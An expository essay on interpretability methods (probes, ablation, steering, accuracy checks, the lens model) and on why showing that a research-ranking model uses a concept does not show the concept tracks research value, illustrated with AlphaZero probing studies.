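# Testing whether a concept drives a model's research rankings and whether it tracks research value

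## What a research-value model is and what can be claimed about a concept inside it

A research-value model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks research ideas or papers by their expected worth. Worth is hard to record, so developers train these models on a proxy, usually citations. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built one called Scientific Judge. Given the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, it generates its reasoning and then the letter of the paper it predicts will get more citations. To rank a set of items, the model can compare every pair, with each item scored by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Tong and colleagues score ideas this way when they use Scientific Judge to train a second model that proposes research.

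A model that judged research well might contain knowledge that its users lack and might want to extract. Chess offers a precedent. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero and used them to train four grandmasters.

In an invented example, a model ranks the abstracts of papers, and researchers find a pattern inside it that they read as "offers a tool others can reuse". The pattern is strong for abstracts that announce a software library, a dataset or a measuring instrument, and almost absent for abstracts that report a single result. The researchers call this concept reusability. Concluding that the model has discovered something about good research would involve several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

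### Reading and changing what a network computes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which can contain thousands of numbers for one abstract. A single neuron's activation is hard to interpret because one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

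A concept is a property of an input that a network may represent internally, such as king safety in a chess position or reusability in a paper. Schut and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a "unit of knowledge", meaning information that helps to solve a task. The broader sense is safer where truth is at issue because it doesn't assume that a concept is useful, and a network can represent properties that aren't.

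A concept vector is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. If $h$ is the list of activations for an abstract and $v$ is the concept vector, the abstract's score on the concept is the inner product $h \cdot v$, which is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching entry of $v$. This assumes that the network stores the concept along a straight line. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption but say that experiments in several domains support it well. They accept that relying on it may miss concepts stored in other ways.

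A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations, without changing the network. For reusability, they would label the work in a few thousand abstracts as reusable or not by hand, then train the probe to find a weighted sum of activations that separates the two groups. The probe's accuracy on new abstracts would show how well the label can be predicted from the activations. The weights of a linear probe can also serve as a concept vector.

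Ablation removes a concept vector from the activations and lets the rest of the network run on what remains. The usual method subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $v$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

Every abstract then scores zero on that vector, and the researchers compare the new ranking with the old one. Steering instead adds a multiple of the vector, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, so that the network processes an abstract as though it showed more of the concept. Schut and colleagues use a variant they call concept amplification.

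The main worked example for all of these methods is AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes it as two components, a neural network and a tree search. The network takes in the current position, the preceding positions and details such as castling rights. Its policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and its value head gives the expected result of the game as a number between −1 and 1. The tree search follows possible continuations, uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and revises the choice of move accordingly. Training starts from random settings and uses no human games. The program plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the move probabilities that the search arrived at and the final result of the game. The value head is the part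 of AlphaZero closest to a research-value model, but it learns from results defined by the rules of chess, whereas a research-value model learns from a proxy. Chess appeals to Schut and colleagues partly because ground truth there is much easier to validate than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

### Readable, used and true

The weakest claim about reusability is that it is readable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. Barez and colleagues accept probing as a way to show this, but list "the model uses P" among the conclusions that a probe cannot support. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that early work largely assumed that a model uses whatever a probe can recover. A network can easily carry information that doesn't affect its output. For example, the activations of a model that reads abstracts probably reveal the length of the text and which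 adjectives the author favors, even if neither affects the ranking.

McGrath and colleagues found a likely instance in AlphaZero. Probes could recover "imbalance", a term in the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish, from the network's early layers. But when they fitted the value head's output to six Stockfish concepts at once, imbalance received a weight of about zero at the end of AlphaZero's training. Probes also could not recover it from the last layer before the two heads. The fit is only a correlation, so it suggests but does not prove that AlphaZero does not use imbalance when it evaluates a position.

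The model uses reusability if its rankings depend on the concept. A use check tests this by ablation or steering. In the invented case, researchers ablate the reusability vector and check whether tool papers fall in the ranking while other papers keep their order. Stating the expected direction beforehand matters because almost any damage to a network changes its output. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) takes this requirement from earlier probing work, along with a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If random removal disturbs the tool papers just as much, the effect is not specific to the reusability vector.

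Use checks can wrongly suggest that a concept is used or that it is unused. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) collects evidence that ablation sometimes leaves enough of a property behind for the model to recover it, and sometimes has its effect mostly by damaging correlated properties. For example, removing reusability might also remove "the authors write software", and the ranking might have depended on that instead. An unchanged ranking doesn't prove that the concept is unused because, as Barez and colleagues note, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another route.

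The claim that would interest a scientist is that reusable papers or projects do better on some outcome recorded outside the model. Testing the claim against such outcomes is called an outcome check. Ablation and steering cannot replace this check because they only produce more output from the model.

"Better" has to refer to a specific result, and the choice of result affects which claims are true. Suppose tool papers collect more citations because everyone who uses the tool cites it as a courtesy. Reusability would then track citation counts, but it might not track research value if value means advancing understanding. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that the probing literature does not always separate the world from the data. For a research-value model, the two differ widely because the training data are only a partial record of how research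 went.

### Two readings of "true"

Even with the result fixed, "reusability is true of research" can be read as a predictive claim or a causal one. The predictive claim is that work with the property does better than work without it, and the causal claim is that giving a project the property makes it do better. The two can differ widely. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 200 projects, half from well-staffed laboratories and half from small ones. Well-staffed projects succeed 60% of the time and small ones 20% of the time, and releasing a tool changes neither rate.

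| | Projects that release a tool | Projects that release none |
|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed laboratories (60% succeed) | 80 | 20 |
| Small laboratories (20% succeed) | 20 | 80 |
| Expected successes | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

Tool projects succeed nearly twice as often, so the predictive reading holds. The causal reading is false because, by construction, staffing produces both the tools and the successes.

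A record of past projects can support the predictive reading directly. Supporting the causal reading requires either changing the projects or defending strong assumptions about why some teams release tools and others do not. For example, a funder could pay for a software engineer on a randomly chosen half of its accepted grants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a similar warning about methods that divide a single prediction among the model's input features. Most of these methods measure associations, and their results are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Authors rarely state these assumptions, and the data satisfy them even more rarely.

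### Four combinations of use and truth

A readable concept can be used or unused, and true or false, in any combination. The examples below are again invented, and "true" is meant in the predictive sense.

| | True of research | False of research |
|---|---|---|
| **Used by the model** | Reusability: ablation pushes tool papers down the ranking, and later researchers do build more on tool papers. | Fashionable vocabulary: ablation pushes down abstracts full of the year's popular terms, but those papers fare no better than others. |
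| **Unused by the model** | Large samples: a probe can read sample size from the activations and ablation leaves the ranking alone, but studies with large samples replicate more often. | A colon in the title: a probe can read it, the ranking ignores it, and it makes no difference to how the work turns out. |

The case to worry about is a model that relies on fashionable vocabulary, which ordinary training could easily produce. If papers on a booming topic drew citations during the years that the training data cover, a model that scores papers higher for using the topic's vocabulary will predict those citations well. It will keep scoring them higher after the boom has passed. A use check would give a positive result both during and after the boom, because the model does rely on the concept.

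Conversely, if papers with larger samples are not cited more, training the model on citations does little to make it weigh sample size, however much sample size matters for replication.

The table doesn't show whether the concept raises or lowers a paper's rank. A model might count reusability against a paper, perhaps because the tool papers in its training data came from a field where papers get few citations. The concept would then be both used and true, but it would make the rankings worse. To detect this, researchers need an accuracy check, which compares the rankings from before and after ablation with outside results.

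### What a funder or a teacher needs to know

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, drew a closely related distinction for Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a prediction among the input features. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The version of the method that breaks the statistical ties between features gave body mass index no credit. The version that preserves those ties gave it some, because body mass index correlates with features the model uses.

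Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change the output of the bank's model. On data from a peer-to-peer lender, changing the features that the tie-breaking version ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response isn't interested in any particular model. In a simulated task with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the tie-respecting version recovered more of the true genes from a sparse linear model. These experiments tested input features, not concept vectors, and being "true to the data" is a weaker standard than being true of research, but the right version for concept vectors also depends on the purpose.

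An applicant who wants a high rank from a research-value model needs to know only that the model uses reusability. A funder who wants good research also needs to know whether reusability tracks research value, and a successful use check shows only what the model rewards. If the rewarded concept is fashionable vocabulary, a funder who relies on it will fund research for its wording rather than its value, and applicants will soon learn to write that way.

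Which reading of "true" a funder needs depends on what the funder plans to do. In the made-up numbers above, 52% of projects that plan to release a tool succeed, against 28% of the rest, so the predictive reading is enough for a funder who only wants to pick projects. A teacher who tells students to build reusable tools, or a funder who makes tool release a condition of every grant, needs the causal reading, because they are trying to change projects and not just choose among them. Persuading all the small laboratories to release tools would leave their success rate at 20%, or lower if the work on the tools took effort away from their research.

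## Why changing a model cannot by itself show that a concept is true of science

A funder cannot infer a claim about research from a successful use check alone. The inference also needs a premise about how accurate the model is, which the funder can establish only from research outcomes.

### Outcomes do not enter a use check

Let $f$ be the research-value model, $X$ a set of abstracts, $v$ the reusability vector, and $f_v$ the model with that vector ablated. The result of the use check is

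$$U = D\big(f(X),\, f_v(X)\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far two rankings differ, for example by counting the pairs of papers that change order. Now let $Y$ be a record of how the papers turned out. $Y$ does not appear in the formula.

The same model and abstracts could occur in two different histories, one where later researchers build on the tool papers and one where they abandon the tools within a year. $U$ has the same value in both, but reusability is true of research only in the first. So no value of $U$ can show whether reusability is true of research. Steering replaces $f_v$ with a different altered model but still doesn't use $Y$. Running the check on other layers, or on a million more abstracts, doesn't help either.

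The argument treats the model as fixed. But past outcomes shaped the model during training, so different outcomes would probably have produced a different model and a different $U$. A use check can therefore provide some information about research, but only to the extent that training made the model's judgments fit the outcomes.

Work on input features makes the same separation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) uses one set of symbols for the true features of an object and another for the values that someone feeds into the algorithm. Changing the fed-in values shows what causes the output of a "technical input / output system" and leaves open what causes what outside the computer. *Null importance* (2026) defines causal relevance by the real response instead. A feature $X_j$ is causally irrelevant if

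$$P(Y \mid \text{do}(X_j = x)) = P(Y \mid \text{do}(X_j = x'))$$

for every pair of values, where "do" means that someone sets the feature, as in the example of paying for software engineers on randomly chosen grants, and doesn't merely observe it. Ablation also sets something, but what it sets is an activation, and what the researchers then record is the model's output and not $Y$.

Calling a concept a "feature" of a model doesn't show that it is true of science. In research on the inner workings of networks, a feature is any meaningful information that researchers can extract from the activations, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). Used this way, the term implies little about the process that generated the data.

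*Amnesic Probing* (2020) ablated linguistic properties from a language model and measured the effect in two ways. The first was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probability distribution over words changed after the ablation and can be computed without knowing the correct word. The second was the share of words that the model predicted correctly. This share rose by 0.21 points after removing the information that marks the start of a phrase, and by 0.32 points after removing the information that marks the end. The paper tentatively suggests that the model had already processed this information in earlier layers, and such small gains prove little about the properties themselves. But without the correct words, it would have been impossible to tell whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

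### The accuracy check

An accuracy check brings in the outcomes. Researchers take pairs of papers whose outcomes they know, count how many pairs the model ranks correctly, ablate the concept, and count again. Suppose that the model is right on $c$ of $n$ pairs and that the ablation flips its answer on $k$ of them. If $a$ of the flips correct a mistake, the other $k - a$ spoil a right answer, and the number of right answers afterwards is

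$$c' = c - (k - a) + a = c - k + 2a.$$

A use check gives $k$, the number of flips, but not $a$. The only upper limits on $a$ are $k$ and $n - c$, the number of mistakes the model originally made.

The best version of Scientific Judge, the citation model that Tong and colleagues trained, was right on 827 of 1,000 test pairs. Nobody has published an ablation of reusability in that model, so the 100 flips below are invented. The more accurate model in the last two rows is also invented.

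| Right before ablation | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 827 | 0 | 100 | 727 |
| 827 | 50 | 50 | 827 |
| 827 | 100 | 0 | 927 |
| 990 | 0 | 100 | 890 |
| 990 | 10 | 90 | 910 |

A model that starts with 827 right answers out of 1,000 can end with an accuracy anywhere from 72.7% to 92.7%, and the use check gives a count of 100 flips in every case. If it ends at 92.7%, the original model was wrong on all 100 pairs that the concept decided and right on 827 of the other 900. A model can therefore be 82.7% accurate overall even when the concept leads it to the wrong answer on every pair the concept decides.

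If a model starts with 990 of 1,000 answers right, flipping 100 answers can correct at most 10 mistakes. At least 90 of the 100 original answers were therefore right, so accuracy must fall to 91.0% or lower. Researchers can know this without looking up the outcomes of the flipped pairs. If the model had put the more reusable paper first in all 100 pairs, then that paper did better in at least 90 of them, even though the rest of the model's computation favored the other paper. This conclusion about papers and their outcomes follows from a use check and one accuracy figure.

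Accuracy has to fall once there are more than twice as many flips as mistakes. A model that gets 827 of 1,000 answers right makes 173 mistakes, so a fall would be guaranteed only with at least 347 flips, which would be a very large effect for a single concept. For 100 flips to guarantee a fall, the model would have to start with more than 950 right answers. Scientific Judge scored below 95% in every field that Tong and colleagues tested, with a best result of 89.7% in mathematics.

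If researchers know the outcomes of the flipped pairs, they can count $a$ directly, but they still need a baseline for judging a fall in accuracy. Damage that flipped 100 pairs at random would make about 83 right answers wrong and about 17 wrong answers right, lowering accuracy from 82.7% to about 76%. Real damage probably flips the pairs with the closest scores first. If the model is right on only 60% of those, flipping 100 of them would lower accuracy to 80.7%. So a fall in accuracy supports reusability only if the flips also pass the use check's two controls, the predicted direction and the comparison with random removal.

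### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer. Tong and colleagues nearly guarantee this for citations by pairing papers only when one has significantly more than the other. But they define a paper's impact as its total expected citations over all future years, and the labels can use only the citations so far, so a paper whose citations come late may be mislabeled. Two proposals of equal worth have no right order, so swapping them neither fixes nor causes an error. The same ablation could also lower a model's accuracy on citations and raise its accuracy on replication.

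The test pairs also have to resemble the cases that people care about. Tong and colleagues matched theirs by field and date, which is a sensible way to remove bias from citation counts. Changing a concept that mainly separates growing fields from shrinking ones would flip few of those pairs, yet that concept might decide a funder's choice between a biology proposal and a physics one. A model that is accurate on ordinary inputs can also fail on odd ones, as with Go engines that beat nearly everyone but lose to opponents who lead them into unusual positions. The argument from 990 right answers fails if the 100 flips come from a different set of papers, because the model could then be wrong on more than 10 of them.

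The calculation measures the concept's effect only if the ablation removes the concept and nothing else. Barez and colleagues list this among the assumptions of amnesic probing, along with the assumption that a probe can read the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tries two removal methods that should be more exact than the original one. It also describes a reverse test, in which researchers add the information back and check whether performance returns to near its original level. If the reusability vector also encodes whether the authors write software, the counts of corrected and spoiled answers remain valid, but they reflect both properties together. Damage to other computations can inflate the number of flips, and compensation by later layers can hide some.

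### The lens model

Psychologists drew the same distinction earlier, for human judges. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a drawing by Fritz Heider, which his colleague Egon Brunswik developed into a framework for experiments. A judge uses cues, such as today's temperature, to infer something they can't observe, such as tomorrow's weather, which is called the criterion. A cue's ecological validity is the strength of its relation to the criterion, and its cue utilization is the strength of its relation to the judgment. The judge's achievement is the correlation between their judgments and the criterion.

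In an early application from 1955, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four factors in their Rorschach inkblot responses. The psychologists' median achievement was 0.47. Hammond could have worked out which factors each psychologist relied on without testing any patient's IQ, but he needed the IQ scores to find out whether those factors were worth relying on.

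The lens model equation shows how the two sides combine. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write it as

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1 - R_e^2)(1 - R_s^2)}.$$

Here $r_a$ is achievement. The other terms come from two linear models that use the same cues, one to predict the criterion and the other to predict the judgments. $R_e$ measures how well the cues predict the criterion, and $R_s$ measures how consistently the judge follows a linear rule. $G$ is the correlation between the two models' predictions, so it is high when the judge's weights on the cues are close to those that best predict the criterion. $C$ is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained.

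Karelaia and Hogarth collected these figures for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. The means were 0.81 for $G$, 0.79 for $R_e$, 0.80 for $R_s$ and 0.05 for $C$. Putting them into the equation gives

$$0.81 \times 0.79 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.61 \times 0.60 \approx 0.53,$$

close to the mean achievement of 0.55 that they report. The two needn't agree exactly, because an average of products is not the product of the averages.

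A smaller invented example illustrates the independence argument in these terms. A model scores papers by adding 0.8 times reusability to 0.6 times fashionable vocabulary, where the two cues are uncorrelated and on the same scale. The score is exactly linear in the cues, so $R_s$ is 1 and the equation's $C$ term drops out. $R_e$ is again 0.79. Researchers then ablate vocabulary, so the model scores papers by reusability alone.

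| What the outcomes depend on | Achievement before ablation | Achievement after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Reusability only | 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.63 | 1 × 0.79 = 0.79 |
| Vocabulary only | 0.6 × 0.79 = 0.47 | 0 × 0.79 = 0 |

The use check gives the same result in both rows, a correlation of 0.8 between the new scores and the old ones. But the ablation improves the model in one world and makes it much worse in the other.

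Ablation improves on the regressions that lens model researchers use to estimate cue utilization, because it changes the judge directly, while regression struggles to separate the effects of correlated cues. This advantage does not extend to estimating ecological validity.

For anyone hoping to learn something new from a model, $C$ may be the most interesting term. If it is well above zero, the judgments and the outcomes are both related to something missing from the researchers' list of cues, or the judge is using a listed cue in a nonlinear way that improves accuracy. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean $C$ of 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or assess the cues themselves, against 0.03 where the experimenter supplied the values. They take this as a sign that the judges relied on information the investigators had left out. Estimating $C$ requires the outcomes too.

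### Being true to the data is not enough

Chen and colleagues tried to settle a dispute over Shapley values that at first looks like one between what a model uses and what is true. Critics of the version that breaks the ties between features object that it tests the model on impossible combinations of features, much as ablation can produce activations that no real abstract would. Some researchers concluded that having two rival versions was a fatal problem for the whole approach.

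But neither version contains the outcomes. For a set $S$ of known features, the tie-respecting and tie-breaking versions calculate

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid S] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{do}(S)],$$

which are both averages of the model's output. An explanation that is "true to the data" in this sense respects how the inputs go together, and it would stay the same if every patient in the data had responded to the drug differently, provided the model stayed the same. Chen and colleagues could say which version recovered more of the causal genes only because they had chosen the 40 genes themselves and built the drug response from them.

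The sparse model in Chen and colleagues' gene experiment, a Lasso regression, tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group and ignore the others, but it may still predict well. When they replaced it with an elastic net, which spreads its weight across correlated genes, the tie-breaking version also recovered more of the true genes. Two models can therefore predict well and use different genes. If a use check finds that an accurate model doesn't use a concept, that is weak evidence against the concept, because the model may be relying on something correlated with it.

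### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan asks what it takes to understand the world through a model. Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation, which he first ran with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbors are of the other kind, and the board ends up segregated. Removing this preference from the rules would stop the sorting, so the preference certainly drives segregation on the board. Whether it also drives segregation in real neighborhoods was an empirical question, and Sullivan credits studies from the early 1990s with the first, limited evidence that it does. She uses the term "link uncertainty" for having too little scientific evidence to connect a model to the thing it is meant to represent.

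She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs, and the link is strong because doctors already know a lot about how cancerous moles look. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records more accurately than its competitors but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence of illness. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. A citation model could go wrong similarly if it tracked which topics already had attention.

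Given five pictures of each person, the third network told photographs of gay and straight people apart with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation. As Sullivan points out, many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. The network's accuracy showed how well it predicted the labels, whereas the theory was about what causes sexual orientation.

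If link uncertainty is the obstacle, looking further inside a model doesn't remove it. In a later paper, Sullivan calls opacity largely an external problem of connecting the model to its target, and says that the higher-level features the model relies on are what matter. Use checks can still identify which features need outside support. They can also count against a model when the outside evidence already exists. For example, a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background is unsuitable, because we already know that snow doesn't determine whether an animal is a wolf. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions whether link uncertainty is the obstacle Sullivan takes it to be, but acknowledges that many others share her view.

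### How far an accurate model is evidence about the world

A defender of use checks could reasonably reply that a research-value model is trained to fit real outcomes, so a concept it relies on probably helps predict them. If the model is accurate, then finding out what it uses is a way to find out what predicts success.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give this reply its most careful form. They separate auditing a model, which calls for suspicion, from scientific inference, in which the scientist trusts the model enough to learn from it. What justifies the trust is how close the model comes to the optimal predictor, the one with the smallest expected error given the available inputs. For a model trained to minimize squared error, the optimal predictor $m$ gives the average outcome for each input. Then for any feature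 $R$ that is among the inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R] = \mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid R].$$

The equation sets a fact about the world, on the left, equal to an average of the model's outputs, on the right. This holds only if the model is optimal. If the model is close to optimal, the average is approximately right.

Their worked example examines how students' mathematics grades relate to their Portuguese grades. A neural network that used all the recorded student attributes had a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a linear model that used only the Portuguese grade. Averaging the network's predictions over students with similar Portuguese grades gave a curve with narrow error bands between grades 8 and 17. Few students had Portuguese grades outside that range, so the true value there could be far from the curve. Even the narrow bands depend on the untestable assumption that the learning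 algorithm would find the optimal model on average over many training sets.

So the reply is right that an accurate model can be evidence about the world, but the equation involves no ablation. If reusability can be read from the abstract and the model is nearly optimal, then comparing the model's average scores for papers with and without reusability shows whether reusability goes with better outcomes, whether or not the model uses it. Freiesleben and colleagues also restrict their theory to the model as a whole. They call the analysis of single elements hopeless, partly because changing an element often doesn't have the effect its supposed meaning suggests. This objection doesn't apply directly to a concept vector, which spreads over many neurons, but their guarantee doesn't cover concept vectors either.

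Training rewards Scientific Judge only for naming the more cited paper of a pair, so an optimal model always names the likelier one, however small its advantage. If tool papers are cited more than otherwise similar papers in 55% of pairs, an optimal model would choose the tool paper in all of them. Ablating reusability could then flip many of the model's choices even though reusability is only weakly associated with citations.

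Near-optimal accuracy is also a weaker guarantee than 99% accuracy. As Freiesleben and colleagues note, a high error rate may mean only that the inputs don't contain enough information, so 82.7% might be nearly the best that anyone could do from titles and abstracts. Nobody knows the ceiling for citations, but if it were 83.7%, an ablation that flips 100 of 1,000 pairs could, apart from chance, correct at most 55 answers while spoiling 45, a net gain of 10. Removing the concept therefore couldn't help much, even if the concept was no better than a coin toss on the pairs it decided.

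Even an optimal model would support only the predictive reading of "true". Freiesleben and colleagues stress that models trained in this way represent associations, and that studies of causality in such models often examine causal effects on the prediction. In the invented data on laboratories and tools, releasing a tool has no effect on success. Yet an optimal model whose only input was whether a project released a tool would rank tool projects higher, and ablating that concept would make its rankings worse, so the concept would pass both the use check and the accuracy check.

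## Probing studies: which concepts can be read from game-playing networks

Researchers have to find a concept in the network before they can ablate it, and they usually look for it with a probe. Board games make this easier because a program can compute many of the labels, such as whether a king is in check. By contrast, a person would have to judge whether the software announced in a paper is reusable.

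### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues treated a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. One of the simplest returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, whose components score features such as mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote code for another 116, including one for whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

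They picked 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, removed duplicate positions, and computed the concepts and AlphaZero's activations for the remaining positions. For concepts with a range of values, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left at least 50,363 training positions per concept.

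Each probe reads a single layer, and its training minimizes

$$\big(g_w(z_d) - c\big)^2 + \lambda |w|,$$

averaged over positions, where $z_d$ is the list of activations at layer $d$, $g_w$ is the probe with weights $w$, and $c$ is the concept's value. The second term penalizes large weights and pushes many of them to zero, so the finished probe is sparse, meaning that it relies on relatively few activations. The score on the test positions is

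$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the probe's prediction for position $i$ and $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that 50% counts as zero.

McGrath and colleagues repeated this for all 20 layers and for networks saved at many points during a million training steps. For many concepts, the scores stayed low throughout the network until about 32,000 steps. After that, they rose quickly over the first layers and typically leveled off by layer 10. Many of the concepts people use to describe chess could therefore be read from a network that had never seen a human game.

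The later layers are harder to explain. McGrath and colleagues infer that these layers either select moves or compute something outside their list of concepts. They also tried a method that breaks the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, but most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. In any network, researchers can only probe for concepts they can already label. Schut and colleagues later extracted concept vectors from AlphaZero without starting from a human-made list of concepts.

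Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in its training. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 of its games against the version from 16,000, and Kramnik attributed this to a better grasp of how much the pieces are worth. He thought the main difference between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. This roughly matches the order in which the concepts gained weight when McGrath and colleagues fitted them to the value head's output. The match makes it more plausible that the concepts matter to AlphaZero's play, but nobody had tested this by changing anything inside the network.

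Some of a network's preferences are accidents of training. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black usually plays either a knight move called the Berlin defense or a small pawn advance on the third move, and many players today consider the two equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times. Two of the networks gave the Berlin defense a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly favored the pawn move. Someone who studied only one of these networks could easily mistake its preference for a discovery about chess. Training a research-value model several times would guard against the same mistake, although the copies could still share errors from the citation data.

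### What the baselines rule out

A high probe score doesn't show that the network learned anything in training, because the probe might have scored as high without that training. McGrath and colleagues use three baselines to check for this.

With the first, they train the probe on the raw input, an encoding of the board. The difference in the number of pawns, for example, is a sum over the squares, so a linear probe can compute it without the network. If a probe predicts a concept much better from layer 10 than from the board, then the probe's ability to compute the concept directly from the board doesn't explain the layer 10 score.

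With the second, they train the probe on a network with random weights. Even random layers combine the squares in so many ways that a probe may find some combinations that track the concept. A low score here means the architecture alone doesn't make the concept readable, so a high score later in training must come from what the network learned.

For the third, they replace the labels with random ones, and the score is zero everywhere. This mainly rules out faults in the procedure, such as positions that appear in both the training and the test data. The test is easy to pass, because no probe could predict random labels for positions it wasn't trained on.

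The board position given as input already determines the value of every concept, so a rise above the baselines means that a layer has made the concept easier to extract, not that the network has added information. McGrath and colleagues relate their scores to predictive V-information, which measures how much information an observer with limited computing power can extract from a signal. For an observer restricted to linear functions, it is proportional to $r^2$.

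When probing a research-value model for reusability, the obvious first baseline is a probe that sees only which words an abstract contains. If words like "library" and "dataset" identify tool papers as well as the model's activations do, a high probe score reflects how people write abstracts. Even a probe that beats all three baselines doesn't show that the model uses the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that concept methods "only represent correlation and not causation". They knew of causal alternatives but preferred an analysis that didn't require them to assume a causal graph, because the graph might misrepresent how the network works.

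### Why "threats" became harder to read

Unlike most concepts, Stockfish's threats score became easier and then harder to predict with a linear probe as AlphaZero grew stronger. Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

One possible explanation is that AlphaZero's later networks no longer use threats, in anything like Stockfish's sense, to evaluate positions. There are at least three others.

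The network may still compute the same score but store it differently. A linear probe misses a concept stored in a nonlinear form, and the penalty on weights makes a sparse probe worse at reading a concept spread thinly over many activations.

AlphaZero may instead have learned a better representation of threats than Stockfish's. The probe's score measures agreement with Stockfish's formula, so it would fall if the network stopped matching the formula's mistakes.

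Finally, the positions used for probing may have become less suitable for testing the network. AlphaZero trains on its own games, while the probes use positions from human games. As its style of play moved away from human play, the network might have continued to encode threats well in positions like those in its own games, but less well in the human ones.

A small calculation shows why the score can't separate these. Let $T$ be Stockfish's threats score, with a variance of 1. Suppose that one network has replaced it with an improved score $T + L$, where $L$ is a correction for things the formula misses, unrelated to $T$ and with a variance of 0.5. A second network has stopped using threats and retains only a blurred trace $T + N$, where $N$ is noise that also has a variance of 0.5. The best linear prediction of $T$ from what is left in either network has

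$$r^2 = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67.$$

The first network relies on a more accurate concept than Stockfish's and the second relies on none, but the probe gives them the same score.

Other results in the paper make the improved-score explanation fairly plausible. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of them the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. They suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead because its search can stop halfway through an exchange. Stockfish searches deeper when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function doesn't need to. If they are right, the probe's worst errors came from positions where the network contained more relevant information than the label. The probe for whether the opponent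 could give checkmate in one move also improved all the way through the network, which suggests that the later layers still compute something about threats.

In the regression fitted to the value head's output, the weight on Stockfish's threats score increased substantially from 32,000 steps onward, which is evidence against AlphaZero having simply dropped the concept. But the regression would also give that score some weight if the value head relied on anything correlated with it, such as an improved version of the concept.

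More probing could narrow the possible explanations a little. Researchers could write a threats score that looks a move or two ahead and test whether it becomes more readable as Stockfish's threats score becomes less readable. They could also use a nonlinear probe, but a powerful enough one would compute the threats itself from any layer that still contains the whole board. Even if the new score were readable, that would not show whether AlphaZero uses it or whether it predicts winning better than Stockfish's.

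### Probes and behavior in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, paired probes with tests of behavior because a network may encode information without using it. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent that Jones trained for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). The agent plays Hex, in which two players take turns filling the cells of a board, and the first to connect their own two edges with an unbroken chain wins. It won 92% of its games against MoHex when playing first on a 9×9 board, a size at which others have shown that MoHex plays perfectly.

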